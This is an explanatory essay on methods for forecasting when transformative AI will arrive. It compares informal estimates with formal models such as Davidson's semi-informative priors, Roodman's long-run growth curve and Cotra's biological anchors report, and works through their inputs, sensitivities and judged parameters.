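# Formal Models and Informal Estimates in Forecasting Transformative AI

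## What counts as a model and what counts as an informal estimate

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on the world is at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. To forecast when it will arrive and what it will do, some forecasters build a mathematical model, which calculates a date from numbers such as the yearly growth of computing power. Others weigh everything they know and state a date or a probability directly. Most of the models include numbers that their builders guessed, so the distinction between the two methods is not sharp.

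In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gives even odds of transformative AI by 2038, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that maintains a detailed model of AI progress, expect AI that can replace all the human researchers at an AI company to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. The forecasts differ partly because the forecasters disagree and partly because they are predicting different milestones.

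### What the forecasts are about

The term "transformative AI" comes from the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined it by comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions. He recognised that this left a great deal to judgement, so he described three kinds of AI that would probably qualify. The first could do the jobs that make up most full-time work worldwide, at roughly the cost of a human worker. The second could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then changes the world as much as those revolutions did. The third is AI-based surveillance or weapons that bring about such a change themselves. AI does not need human-like consciousness or skill at everything to qualify.

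*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects to the definition of transformative AI because it is far from obvious what a change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would look like. Karnofsky's colleague Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, concedes that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it. Ord defends vague terms like this by comparing them to a cloud on a hike. Hikers who climb towards the cloud cannot say at which step they entered it, but it was still worth planning for. That seems right for a forecast made from a distance, but less helpful now that some people place current systems inside the cloud.

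A more serious problem when comparing forecasts is that they may predict different events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, distinguishes between when a capability first exists, when people use it widely, and when it measurably changes society. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories adopted electricity. Software spreads much faster, so AI's effects may not take as long, but an AI researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right. Most forecasting methods predict capability. Transformative AI is defined by its effects, so a forecaster using these methods must also assume how quickly the effects follow.

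A *timeline* is a probability distribution over the date at which a stated milestone is reached. People often shorten it to one year, but Ord shows that this leaves out how the probability is spread. Early in 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project published a distribution for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The distribution peaked in 2028, but Kokotajlo put only a 27% chance on arrival by then. The median was 2030, and a tenth of the probability lay more than 25 years away.

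*Takeoff* is the period from AI that noticeably speeds up AI research to AI far beyond the best humans. It can be short even if the wait before it is long. In some of the simulations behind the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the last part of takeoff, from AI that matches the best human researchers to superintelligence, takes months. In others, the acceleration stalls until more computing power becomes available.

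### Why longtermists want a date

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily, or most, in what we do now. Barrett and Schmidt's *Longtermist political philosophy* defines weak longtermism as the view that improving the long-term future is among the key moral priorities of our time, and strong longtermism as the view that it is the key priority. *Essays on Longtermism*, edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), roughly defines longtermism as the weaker claim and considers effects thousands or even millions of years away. The best-known defence of the stronger claim is a paper by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. According to Thornley's *Summary: The Case for Strong Longtermism*, they think wide acceptance of strong longtermism would change much of what we prioritise.

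Prioritisation here means deciding which problems get limited money and working years. A technology that could reshape civilisation is an obvious candidate for someone who cares about the far future, but the strength of the case depends on how likely the technology is to come soon. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at at least 10%. He wrote that without this view the foundation would probably still have worked on AI risk, but given it lower priority.

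The date also affects what someone should do after choosing the cause. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) splits the good that a person can do into two products. One is the reduction in the risk of an AI takeover, multiplied by how valuable the future would be without a takeover. The other is the improvement in that future, multiplied by the chance of avoiding a takeover. All four quantities change with the date. Outreach to school pupils is worth little if AI automates AI research by the end of 2027, and much more if that happens in 2045. The speed of takeoff also matters, because a slow one gives institutions time to notice a problem and respond.

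### Probabilities for something that has never happened

A probability for transformative AI is a degree of belief, because there is no record of similar cases like the many past days a weather forecaster can consult before giving a 10% chance of rain. Someone who gives transformative AI a 10% chance is about as confident of it as they would be of drawing the only red ball from an urn of ten. Degrees of belief have to be consistent (the chance of arrival by 2040 cannot be lower than the chance by 2035), but two people can have consistent beliefs, look at the same evidence and still disagree. In November 2026, the evaluation group METR reported that progress at the AI company Anthropic had sped up sharply. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), then put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, while Lifland and colleagues, who had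 the same report, put it above 50%.

We can test degrees of belief by checking many forecasts together. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about a tenth of the events they give a 10% chance will happen. Sarma and colleagues point out that this field has no stock of resolved forecasts to test this way. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's model, even with the most aggressive of its authors' settings, gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that METR's report implied three months later. One such surprise is weak evidence of poor calibration, because events that a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a 4% chance still happen one time in 25. The modellers nevertheless took it as a sign that something in the model was wrong, which seems sensible because the miss concerned what the model is meant to forecast.

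Karnofsky also indicated how far his estimate might move. He was fairly confident that a maximally thorough investigation would give a probability of at least 10%, and highly confident that it would give at least 1%. Few informal forecasts include this information.

### From a guess to a fitted model

Karnofsky's 10% is an *informal estimate*, meaning a probability or date that someone reaches by overall judgement rather than by a written calculation. An informal estimate can still be careful. Karnofsky had read the expert surveys and spent about a year on the question, and he relied most on long technical discussions with a few AI researchers. But the basis was, in his words, "a large number of undocumented conversations", so nobody else can check how he reached 10% or say which conversation would have made it 5%.

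A *decomposed estimate* is a number computed from several simpler numbers, each estimated by judgment. A post on the blog Multiplier uses one to assess whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy. It starts from another researcher's rough view of when the most important decisions about AI will fall: 15% of their importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. It then multiplies the first share by 3 and the last by one third, on the grounds that one person's work counts for more if events come early. After rescaling to 100%, the share before 2029 rises from 15% to 44%, and the degree is no longer worthwhile. The post says the multipliers are "quite possibly" totally wrong, but readers can see which guess changed the answer and replace it with their own.

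The AI Futures Model is a *model with mostly judged parameters*. A parameter is a number that the modeller must supply before the equations give a result. The model's equations link computing power, human labour and AI's own contribution to research, and they are run forward year by year. A decomposed estimate has no such equations. But the AI Futures Project says that data support only some of the parameter values and that the rest are "intuitive guesses".

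A *model fitted to data* takes its main numbers from observation. The same group describes a very simple one, which extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI companies until it makes up most of the world economy. Revenue was about $20 billion a year in late 2025 and growing about 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The model still relies on judgement for one input, the level of revenue that would show AI can do nearly everything. Nobody knows that level, and it can't be estimated by fitting a trend to past revenue.

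### A toy model

The revenue calculation has the simplest form a timeline model can take. Put computing power in place of money and suppose that transformative AI needs a certain amount of computation for its training, counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). If the largest training run today uses less than that, and the amount grows by the same factor every year, then

years to wait = log10(required / available) / log10(yearly growth factor)

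The top of the fraction is the number of orders of magnitude (factors of ten) still missing, and the bottom is the number gained each year. In an invented example, 10^30 FLOP is required, 10^26 is available, and the available amount grows 10x a year. Four orders of magnitude are missing and one is gained each year, so the wait is 4 years. If growth is 4x a year, the wait is 6.6 years.

Better algorithms can account for the difference between those growth rates. *Effective compute* is training computation multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms. If spending and hardware raise training computation 4x a year, and better algorithms each year achieve the same performance with 2.5 times less computation, effective compute grows 4 × 2.5 = 10x a year. As Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, "the same performance" has to be defined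 by a particular test, and a different test may give a different efficiency gain.

Researchers can measure the computation available today fairly well from the number of chips and how long they run. They can also measure past growth fairly well, but the formula needs future growth, which may slow if chips, money or electricity run short. They cannot measure the required computation, because no one has built the system in question. Bio Anchors, the best-known model of this type, sets that number by comparison with the human brain.

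*Sensitivity analysis* means changing one input at a time to see how far the result moves.

| Change to the invented inputs | Years to wait |
|---|---|
| None (10^30 required, 10^26 available, 10x growth) | 4.0 |
| Growth of 4x a year | 6.6 |
| Available computation 10^27 | 3.0 |
| Required computation 10^28 | 2.0 |
| Required computation 10^34 | 8.0 |

If available computation grows tenfold a year, a tenfold error in the estimate of required computation shifts the forecast date by only one year, because the date depends on the logarithm of the requirement. But a guess about a machine nobody has built can be wrong by much more than tenfold.

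*Monte Carlo simulation* means running a model many times with inputs drawn from distributions, to get a distribution of results. For example, the exponent of the required computation might fall anywhere from 28 to 34 with equal chance, and growth might be either 4x or 10x, also with equal chance. A computer draws a value for each, works out the wait and repeats this thousands of times. A tenth of the waits are below 3.2 years, half are below 6.2 and nine tenths are below 11.3. This spread comes entirely from the ranges somebody chose for the inputs, so it is not itself a finding about the world. Raising the upper exponent from 34 to 40 would make the late dates even later.

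### Where the numbers come from

A *measured parameter* is an input that the modeller takes directly from data or fits to data, such as the 4.1-fold growth in revenue. An *adjusted parameter* is one that the modeller starts from data and then changes by judgement. For example, Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years by August 2026, but Lifland and colleagues entered 5x to 7x for current growth because they expected growth to slow. A *judged parameter* is one that the modeller sets by judgement because no data determine it.

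A small model from the same August update combines a formal structure with informal estimates. It uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, to forecast when the Automated Coder will arrive. This is an AI so good at coding that a leading AI company would sooner give up its human engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2x, between the 1.04x to 1.2x found in a METR study, probably an underestimate, and the 4x average from a survey of Anthropic's staff. The staff surveys implied a doubling time of about two months. Correcting for one unusually strong AI model raised this to 3.5 months, and Kokotajlo settled on 5, partly out of respect for colleagues who felt that progress was slower. The uplift that corresponds to an Automated Coder, 20x, is also a judgment.

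Extra speed must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings. If each doubling takes 5 months, this growth takes about 21 months and ends in spring 2028. If each takes 3.5 months, it ends in late 2027, so deferring to colleagues on the doubling time changes the end date by about half a year.

A *structural assumption* is a choice about which quantities a model contains and how they are linked, rather than what their values are. The toy model assumes steady growth and leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up its own development. In the 2025 version of the AI Futures Model, the central trend was the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI completes with a given success rate. Kokotajlo assumed that each doubling of the horizon would come more easily than the one before. When the difficulty of doublings was held constant and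 nothing else changed, the Automated Coder arrived five years later, in 2034. He also wondered whether the Automated Coder required a horizon of one month or a hundred years.

Forecasters also use judgement to adjust a model's output, and the forecast they then state is called an *all-things-considered forecast*. In December 2025, Eli Lifland's median from the model for the Automated Coder was late 2030, and he moved it to mid-2032, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model. This raises the question of what the calculation adds if judgement both supplies the inputs that decide the date and corrects the result.

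## Forecasts from base rates and long-run growth

In 2020 and 2021, two researchers at Open Philanthropy published forecasts that use almost no information about AI systems. One asked how long ambitious technologies usually take to build, and the other fitted a curve to 12,000 years of world economic growth. Both took an *outside view*, which starts from how often similar things have happened and ignores the details of the case at hand. The mathematics in both is exact, so it is fairly easy to see where the forecasts rely on judgement.

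### A rule for repeated failure

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, forecasts artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field, and has since learned only how much effort went into the research each year and that nobody has yet built AGI. Davidson works out what probability this person should give to AGI being built by 2036, a date he picked so that readers could compare the answer with Karnofsky's 2016 estimate of 10%.

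The mathematician Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and initially assumed that every value of that chance was equally likely. With years of AI research as the trials, his method gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But it also implies that in 1956 AGI had a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten, which is too high given what people already knew about how long research projects take.

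Davidson keeps the method and changes the starting belief. Let p be the unknown yearly chance of success, and suppose that the first year's chance, averaged over everything p might be, is 1/N. A convenient way to express this is to spread belief over p in proportion to (1 − p)^(N−2), which has an average of 1/N. (If N is 2, this is Laplace's flat line.) A failed year then multiplies the belief in each value of p by the probability of failing, 1 − p. After n failed years, belief is in proportion to (1 − p)^(N+n−2). That is the original curve with N + n in place of N, so the chance of success in the next year is

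1 / (N + n)

It is as if the isolated person had seen N trials before 1956, one of which succeeded, and then n more that all failed.

The chance over several years comes from multiplying the yearly chances of failure. With N = 300 and 64 failed years by the end of 2020, the chance of failure is 363/364 in 2021, 364/365 in 2022, and so on up to 378/379 in 2036. Each denominator cancels the next numerator, which leaves 363/379. The chance of success within the 16 years is therefore

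1 − 363/379 = 4.2%

Under this rule, 64 years of failed attempts to build AGI only lower the yearly chance of success from 1/300 to 1/364, so those failures are a weak argument that AGI must be far off, though people sometimes cite them as one. Someone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 at 1% must have thought, before anybody tried, that it would probably take many centuries.

### What moves the answer

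The table gives Davidson's results for the chance of AGI by 2036 when each calendar year counts as one trial.

| First-year chance | Counting from 2000 | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 1650 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 19% | 12% | 3.7% |
| 1/100 | 12% | 8.9% | 3.3% |
| 1/300 | 4.8% | 4.2% | 2.3% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

Possible start dates include about 2000, when a billion dollars first bought computing power comparable to a human brain's, and around 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought in symbols. The choice matters a good deal if the initial estimate was optimistic, but hardly at all otherwise. Counting from 5000 BC gives about 0.2% whatever the first-year chance, but only because a year of ancient history then gets the same weight as a year of modern research. When Davidson weighted the years by population, economic growth or technological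 progress, the result for N = 300 rose to about 3%.

A trial can also be a 1% increase in the total years of work that AI researchers have ever done, instead of a calendar year. The number of AI papers had grown about 11% a year, compared with about 4.3% for American research as a whole, so trials in AI were occurring unusually fast. This definition raises the central estimate from 4% to 8%. Defining a trial as a 1% increase in the computation used for the largest AI system raises the estimate to 15%, partly because Davidson gave a later start date more weight in this version.

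Counting computation also requires forecasting spending. For N = 300, one version gives a probability of 7% if the most expensive training run by 2036 costs $100 million and 13% if it costs $100 billion. Davidson assumes $1 billion in his central case. That figure now looks too low given the leading AI companies' revenue, and a higher one would raise the probability.

Davidson put 30% of the weight on each kind of trial and 10% on AGI being impossible. He then reduced the weight on the versions that had given AGI a good chance of arriving by 2020. His overall estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, and other inputs he found plausible gave 1% to 18%. He says he set the weights by intuition. The first-year chance and the start date are also judgements. The formula can't supply these judgements, but it keeps them consistent with one another and shows which of them matter.

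Davidson also calculated that the 8% falls to 4.6% for someone who was sure that AGI would not arrive by the end of 2025. It did not arrive, so 4.6% is the figure to use now. That is far more cautious than the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027, but the two don't contradict each other, because Davidson meant his estimate as a starting point for people to update with what they know about AI. To move from 4.6% to even odds, they would need evidence about 20 times as probable if AGI is coming by 2036 as if it isn't. That is strong evidence, but several years of watching AI systems improve could plausibly provide it.

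### Which technologies is AGI like?

Everything above depends on N, which Davidson gets by comparing AGI with groups of other achievements. This runs into the *reference-class problem*. Any event belongs to many groups, success is more frequent in some than in others, and we can't determine from the frequencies which group to use.

The group Davidson trusts most is ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field has set out to build. He lists 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. After adjusting for the failures this list leaves out, he gets a first-year chance of 1/50 on optimistic assumptions and 1/300 on conservative ones. Technologies that transformed work and society are much rarer. He assumes there have been two, which puts the chance for AGI below 1/130.

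The best data concern famous mathematical conjectures. The research group AI Impacts found that an unsolved conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year. But Davidson considers this the least informative of his comparisons, because proving a theorem is not much like building AGI. He therefore uses judgement to give the best-measured number the least weight.

Reviewers suggested other groups, including ancient ambitions, such as immortality and turning lead into gold, and inventions that were thought of long before they were built, such as the computer. Davidson did not work out what these would imply. He thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three in either direction. Varying N from 100 to 900 turns the 4.2% into a range from about 9% to under 2%.

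In the discussion of *Report on Semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a post introducing the work, one reader objected that the same reasoning should apply to mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality and accurate forecasts ten years ahead. Davidson had anticipated a similar objection. If ten fields are each trying to build a transformative technology, giving all of them a high chance of success in the first year implies far more inventions than anyone expects, so he capped that chance at about 1/100. He adds that each technology needs its own inputs, and that hardly anyone now works on alchemy. This seems a fair reply, but he has little confidence in the exact ceiling, and someone impressed by the objection could reasonably choose a lower first-year chance.

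A reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a visual guide to the method, made the more basic complaint that AI research has no clear-cut "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability. Davidson agrees that the trials are a simplification. He regards the formula as a way of spreading belief over the total effort AGI might need, and he tested it against versions in which researchers must achieve several separate things. With the chance of success in the first century held at about 25%, requiring two achievements raises the 4.2% to 5.4%, and requiring a hundred raises it to 6.9%. The simplification therefore has a limited effect on the estimate, but the tests don't help with choosing N.

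Davidson suggested testing the method on technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important, to see whether it would have given sensible probabilities. He had not done this when he published. The test would probably be more useful than any further refinement of the formula.

### A curve through 12,000 years

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, looked for a pattern in the growth of human society over many millennia. The details are in a technical paper, Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). It concerns gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. World product doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas the earliest doublings may have taken thousands of years. Roodman describes this acceleration with an equation that, in simplified form, is

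growth rate = s × Y^B + δ + random shocks

Y is world product, s reflects how much of it people reinvest, and δ is usually negative and stands for wear and loss. B determines how the growth rate depends on the size of the economy. If B is zero, the growth rate is constant apart from the shocks. If B is positive, a bigger economy grows faster, as we might expect if more people have more ideas and everybody can copy them. The shocks allow for history to have gone differently, since an epidemic, for example, might have delayed the wheel by a thousand years. Roodman's main technical contribution was to let shocks act at every moment and then find the values of s, B, δ and the size of the shocks that make the recorded history most probable.

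His preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Leaving aside δ and the shocks, each doubling of output then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, or about 1.46, so each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before. If the next doubling takes 10 years, the ones after it take 6.8, 4.7 and 3.2 years, and infinitely many doublings fit into less than 32 years, so output becomes infinite at a definite date. With the shocks included, the median date is 2047, and the probability that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69.

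Roodman takes the prediction of infinite output as a sign that the equation omits something that starts to matter when growth is very fast. For instance, it assumes that investment and invention take effect instantly, and it leaves out the limited supply of energy. When he added a natural resource that production uses up, simulated output shot upwards and then collapsed to zero. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly even growth suggest. Output could rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or it could crash, and in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* he thought some mixture of the two more likely than either alone.

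In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a similar equation to 2,000 years of world population and found that its projected population became infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The curve fitted the past very well but stopped matching actual growth soon after it was published. Births per woman worldwide fell from about 5 in the early 1950s to about 2.5 in the late 2010s, and population growth had slowed to around 1% a year by the time the predicted date passed.

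### What the fitting leaves to judgement

The values of s, B and δ are measured parameters in the sense that Roodman fitted them to data. There are no records of world output in 10,000 BC, so he multiplied other scholars' population estimates by an income per person, which he set at a subsistence level of $400 a year for the earliest dates. From the year 1 he relied on the economic historian Angus Maddison, and he filled the gaps before 1500 by assuming that income moved with population. As a result, world income per person falls slightly between 1300 and 1400 in his series, although historians think that average income in Europe rose after the Black Death.

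Changing these reconstructions moves the date by only a few years. Roodman gave the oldest figures a third of the weight of modern ones. When he divided the earliest figures by about 2.7 and reduced later ones by less, the median date moved from 2047 to 2050. When he multiplied the figures by the same factors instead, it moved to 2043.

The choice of data matters more. A series that goes back a million years gives a date of 2060 with yearly figures after 1950, and 2041 with one figure per decade. Roodman "mildly" prefers to start in 10,000 BC, partly because the arrival of language had changed how technology spread. With data only up to 2000, his own series gives 2031, and one by the economist Bradford De Long gives 2022, which has already passed.

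The choice of curve is a structural assumption that fitting cannot remove. The economist Robin Hanson described a similar history as several overlapping phases of steady growth, and suggested that in the next phase the economy will double within days. Ronald Lee used equations in which growth can speed up forever without output ever becoming infinite. Even Roodman's own equation gives very different results for different quantities. It puts the explosion in 2175 when fitted to population, but before 6600 BC in a typical simulated history when fitted to world income per person.

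Fitting finds the best curve of a given type for a given series, but a person has to choose the type and the series. This choice is another case of the reference-class problem. The present century is part of both 12,000 years of accelerating growth and about 150 years of steady growth in the richest countries, and extrapolating these two histories gives very different forecasts.

### Slower growth since 1960

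Growth since 1960 is the most damaging evidence against the curve. As Roodman himself shows, it has fallen further and further behind the fitted equation's predictions. Without shocks or losses, the growth rate in the equation equals 1/(B × the number of years left before the explosion). For an explosion in 2047, that means growth of about 6.5% in 2019 and nearly 9% in 2026. Actual growth has been around 3% in most recent years.

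Roodman's reply is that economists can explain the long acceleration more easily than the recent steadiness. Standard models produce steady growth only because their builders assume that something, such as population or technology, grows steadily. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, offers a fuller answer, which also appears in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*. New ideas get harder to find, so it takes a growing population just to keep growth constant. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again, and growth accelerated. Then people in richer countries began having fewer children. More output no longer meant more people, and growth has been roughly steady since about 1880. AI that can do the work of researchers could restart the acceleration, because more output would pay for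 more AI. (Davidson later built a model of takeoff around this kind of feedback.)

This explains the slowdown well, but it undermines 2047 as a forecast. If Davidson is right, the acceleration stopped when the link between output and population broke, and it will resume only when AI can stand in for the missing people. The history of world product does not show when that will happen, so a forecaster needs other evidence to estimate the date.

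## Models that start from the computation of the human brain

Human brains already do the work that transformative AI would take over, so the amount of computation in a brain is a clue to how much a machine would need. Cotra (2020) used this idea to build a timeline model at Open Philanthropy, in the report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, commonly called Bio Anchors. The model works much like the toy model above, except that it uses a wide probability distribution for the required computation, which better algorithms reduce every year.

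According to a visual guide to the report by the research group Epoch AI, the model estimates when a developer could afford the computation to train one very large AI model, many copies of which would together be transformative. Missing data or regulation could delay transformative AI beyond that date, and a cheaper method could bring it forward. Cotra guessed that these possibilities roughly cancel out.

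### From a brain to a training run

The calculation starts with a study by Joe Carlsmith, also at Open Philanthropy, that estimates how much computation it would take to do what the brain does. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses (connections between nerve cells), and each passes on a signal roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second. Nobody knows how many arithmetic operations it takes to match one signal, so Carlsmith's range is wide, from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. Cotra uses 10^15 as her central value.

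An artificial network might need more or less computation than the brain. Machines tend to use 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as their natural counterparts, but a transformative model could do without many of the abilities that animals needed to survive. Cotra also thought that an AI system with about as much computation as a bee's brain seemed about as sophisticated as a bee. She weighed these considerations by intuition and assumed ten times the brain's computation, or 10^16 FLOP per *subjective second*, the time in which a model takes in as much data as a person does in a second.

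She then needed the number of parameters, which in a neural network are the values that training adjusts. Existing networks perform about 1 to 100 operations per parameter each time they run. Cotra assumed that a transformative model would run 0.1 to 10 times a second, roughly in line with how often synapses fire and how fast people speak and react. This gives about 3 × 10^14 parameters. Networks with more parameters need more training data, so the computation for the whole training run is

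training FLOP = F × H × K × P^0.8

F is the 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, P is the number of parameters and K is a constant estimated from existing networks. K × P^0.8 is the number of data points, and H is the number of subjective seconds that each one takes. The exponent of 0.8 is a compromise between theory, which suggested 1, and studies of real networks, which had found values from 0.37 to 1.39. With Cotra's central values, the product of all the terms except H is very roughly 10^30 FLOP.

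### Effective horizon length

H is the *effective horizon length*, which Cotra calls her biggest source of uncertainty. Training makes small changes to a network and keeps the ones that improve its performance. The effective horizon length is how much data the network must process, on average, to tell whether a change helped. This may take about a second if the task is predicting the next word of a text, or years if it is running a company. The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* traces the discussion of AI "horizons" back to this idea, but the effective horizon length concerns training, unlike the time horizon defined earlier.

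Cotra's case for a long horizon begins with how inefficiently AI learned in 2020. GPT-3, then the leading language model, had trained on about 3,000 years' worth of human reading and was still much less useful than a person in almost any job that involves language. A transformative model would have to pick up new skills about as efficiently as people do. Decades of work had not brought standard training methods close to that efficiency, so Cotra expected that training would have to produce a model with its own, better way of learning. Animals evolved their ways of learning over a very large number of generations, each lasting months or years. Finding out which of two models learns better might also take months or years of experience.

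There are also good reasons to expect a shorter horizon. People can rate a model's actions as it goes along, just as parents approve of a child brushing its teeth long before they see any benefit. A model can also learn short steps of reasoning and string them together, and it may need few examples of long-range skills. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota beat human players with a horizon of about 2 minutes, although a game lasts about 20 minutes.

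Cotra tried a simple way of combining short and long horizons. A fraction q of the training data goes to skills with the shortest horizon, the same fraction of the remainder goes to the next shortest, and so on, from one second up to 10^9 seconds (about 32 years). No data determine q, and raising it from 0.2 to 0.8 shortens the effective horizon from 4.4 years to 15 minutes, which reduces the training computation by a factor of about 150,000.

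### The six anchors

Cotra solved this by splitting H into three ranges, treating each as a separate hypothesis, and adding three hypotheses that use other biological comparisons. The six hypotheses are the "anchors". The medians are for 2020 algorithms.

| Anchor | What sets the requirement | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A human brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
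| Short horizon | The formula above, with H from 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | The same formula, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes and H from 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | The formula above, with H from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | The formula above, with H from 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | The computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
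| More than all of these | | | 10% |

(Epoch AI's guide swaps the weights of the short and long horizons.)

The lifetime anchor starts from 10^15 FLOP per second for 10^9 seconds, or 10^24 FLOP. That is only about ten times what DeepMind used to train AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft. AI systems need far more practice than people, so Cotra multiplied by about 1,000, a figure she chose "somewhat arbitrarily". She also cut off the lowest part of every distribution, because some company would presumably have trained a transformative model already if doing so took as little computation as AlphaStar. The cutoff raised the lifetime median from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP.

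For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that 10^21 animals were alive at any time over 10^16 seconds, each with about the computing power of a nematode worm (10^4 FLOP per second), for a total of 10^41 FLOP. She thought engineers could probably improve on evolution but, in what she calls "an easy fudge", left the estimate unchanged, partly to make up for anything she had missed.

Cotra roughly tested the genome anchor. If it were right, a neural network between a bee's brain and a mouse's brain in size could have been trained for about $2 million to master new video games as quickly as a person does. Researchers had tried to build AI that learns this way and had not succeeded. If a network of that size needs the usual number of parameters, the training would cost about $200 million, which could explain why nobody had done it.

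Cotra worked out the weights from the top down, starting with a 90% chance that the evolution anchor's amount of computation would be enough and an 80% chance that the long-horizon amount would be. She gave 35% in total to the three hypotheses that required the least computation, and 30% to the medium horizon because it seemed the most likely. That left 15% for the long horizon and 10% for evolution. She could see how someone might give the long-horizon amount a one-third chance of being enough instead of 80%, which would move a lot of probability to very late dates.

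### From computation to a date

Three trends then close the gap between required and available computation. Better algorithms halve the requirement every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor, until it has fallen by two to five orders of magnitude. The price of computation halves every 2.5 years and levels off after falling by six orders of magnitude. The most anyone will spend on a training run reaches $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years after that, up to 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy.

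The medium-horizon median is 3 × 10^34 FLOP in Cotra's model, which assumes that this requirement halves every two years, so by 2025 it is about 5 × 10^33. A dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020. Under the price assumption it buys 4 × 10^17 in 2025, so $1 billion buys 4 × 10^26, which is about 7.1 orders of magnitude too little. Better algorithms and higher spending each close 0.15 of an order of magnitude a year, and falling hardware prices close 0.12, so the training run becomes affordable after about 17 years, in 2042. In the full model the trends slow as they approach their ceilings, which makes the date later.

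Cotra's model does this for the whole distribution. The share of the distribution that is affordable in a given year is the probability of transformative AI by that year. If the requirement is higher than all six anchors, the model assumes that nobody will meet it this century. The resulting probabilities are about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 and considered medians from 2040 to 2080 plausible. In the post releasing the report, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she warned that the estimates were "very much in flux".

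At the rates in the example, a tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by about 2.4 years. Using the short- or long-horizon median instead of the medium-horizon one moves it by about eight years.

### Which inputs are measured

| Input | Value | Where it comes from | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genome size | 7.5 × 10^8 bytes | Genetics | Measured |
| Price of computation in 2020 | 10^17 FLOP per dollar | Hardware and training costs | Measured, roughly |
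| Computation of the brain | 10^15 FLOP per second | Synapse counts and firing rates, then a guess at the FLOP per signal | Adjusted |
| Parameters | 3 × 10^14 | Ratios in existing networks, then a guess at how often the model runs | Adjusted |
| Data exponent | 0.8 | Theory and conflicting studies | Adjusted |
| Future hardware prices | Halving every 2.5 years | Past trend, with a guessed ceiling | Adjusted |
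| Algorithmic progress | Halving every 2 to 3.5 years | Mainly one study, then slowed down | Adjusted |
| Future spending | $1 billion in 2025, then doubling every 2 years | A view of what companies and governments would pay | Judged |
| Model's computation compared with the brain's | 10 times | Loose comparisons with machines and animals | Judged |
| Effective horizon length | 1 to 10^9 seconds | Arguments about learning | Judged |
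| Weights of the anchors | 5% to 30% | Plausibility | Judged |

The best-measured input, the size of the genome, affects only an anchor with a 10% weight. The inputs set by judgment have much larger effects. If a transformative model needed 100 times the brain's computation instead of ten times, it would also have more parameters and need more data, so training it would take more than 60 times as much computation. That would delay the date in the example by about four years.

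*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, an early response, points out that the distribution for required computation spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, and that Cotra spent most of her time on that distribution and relatively little on the three trends.

### Algorithmic progress

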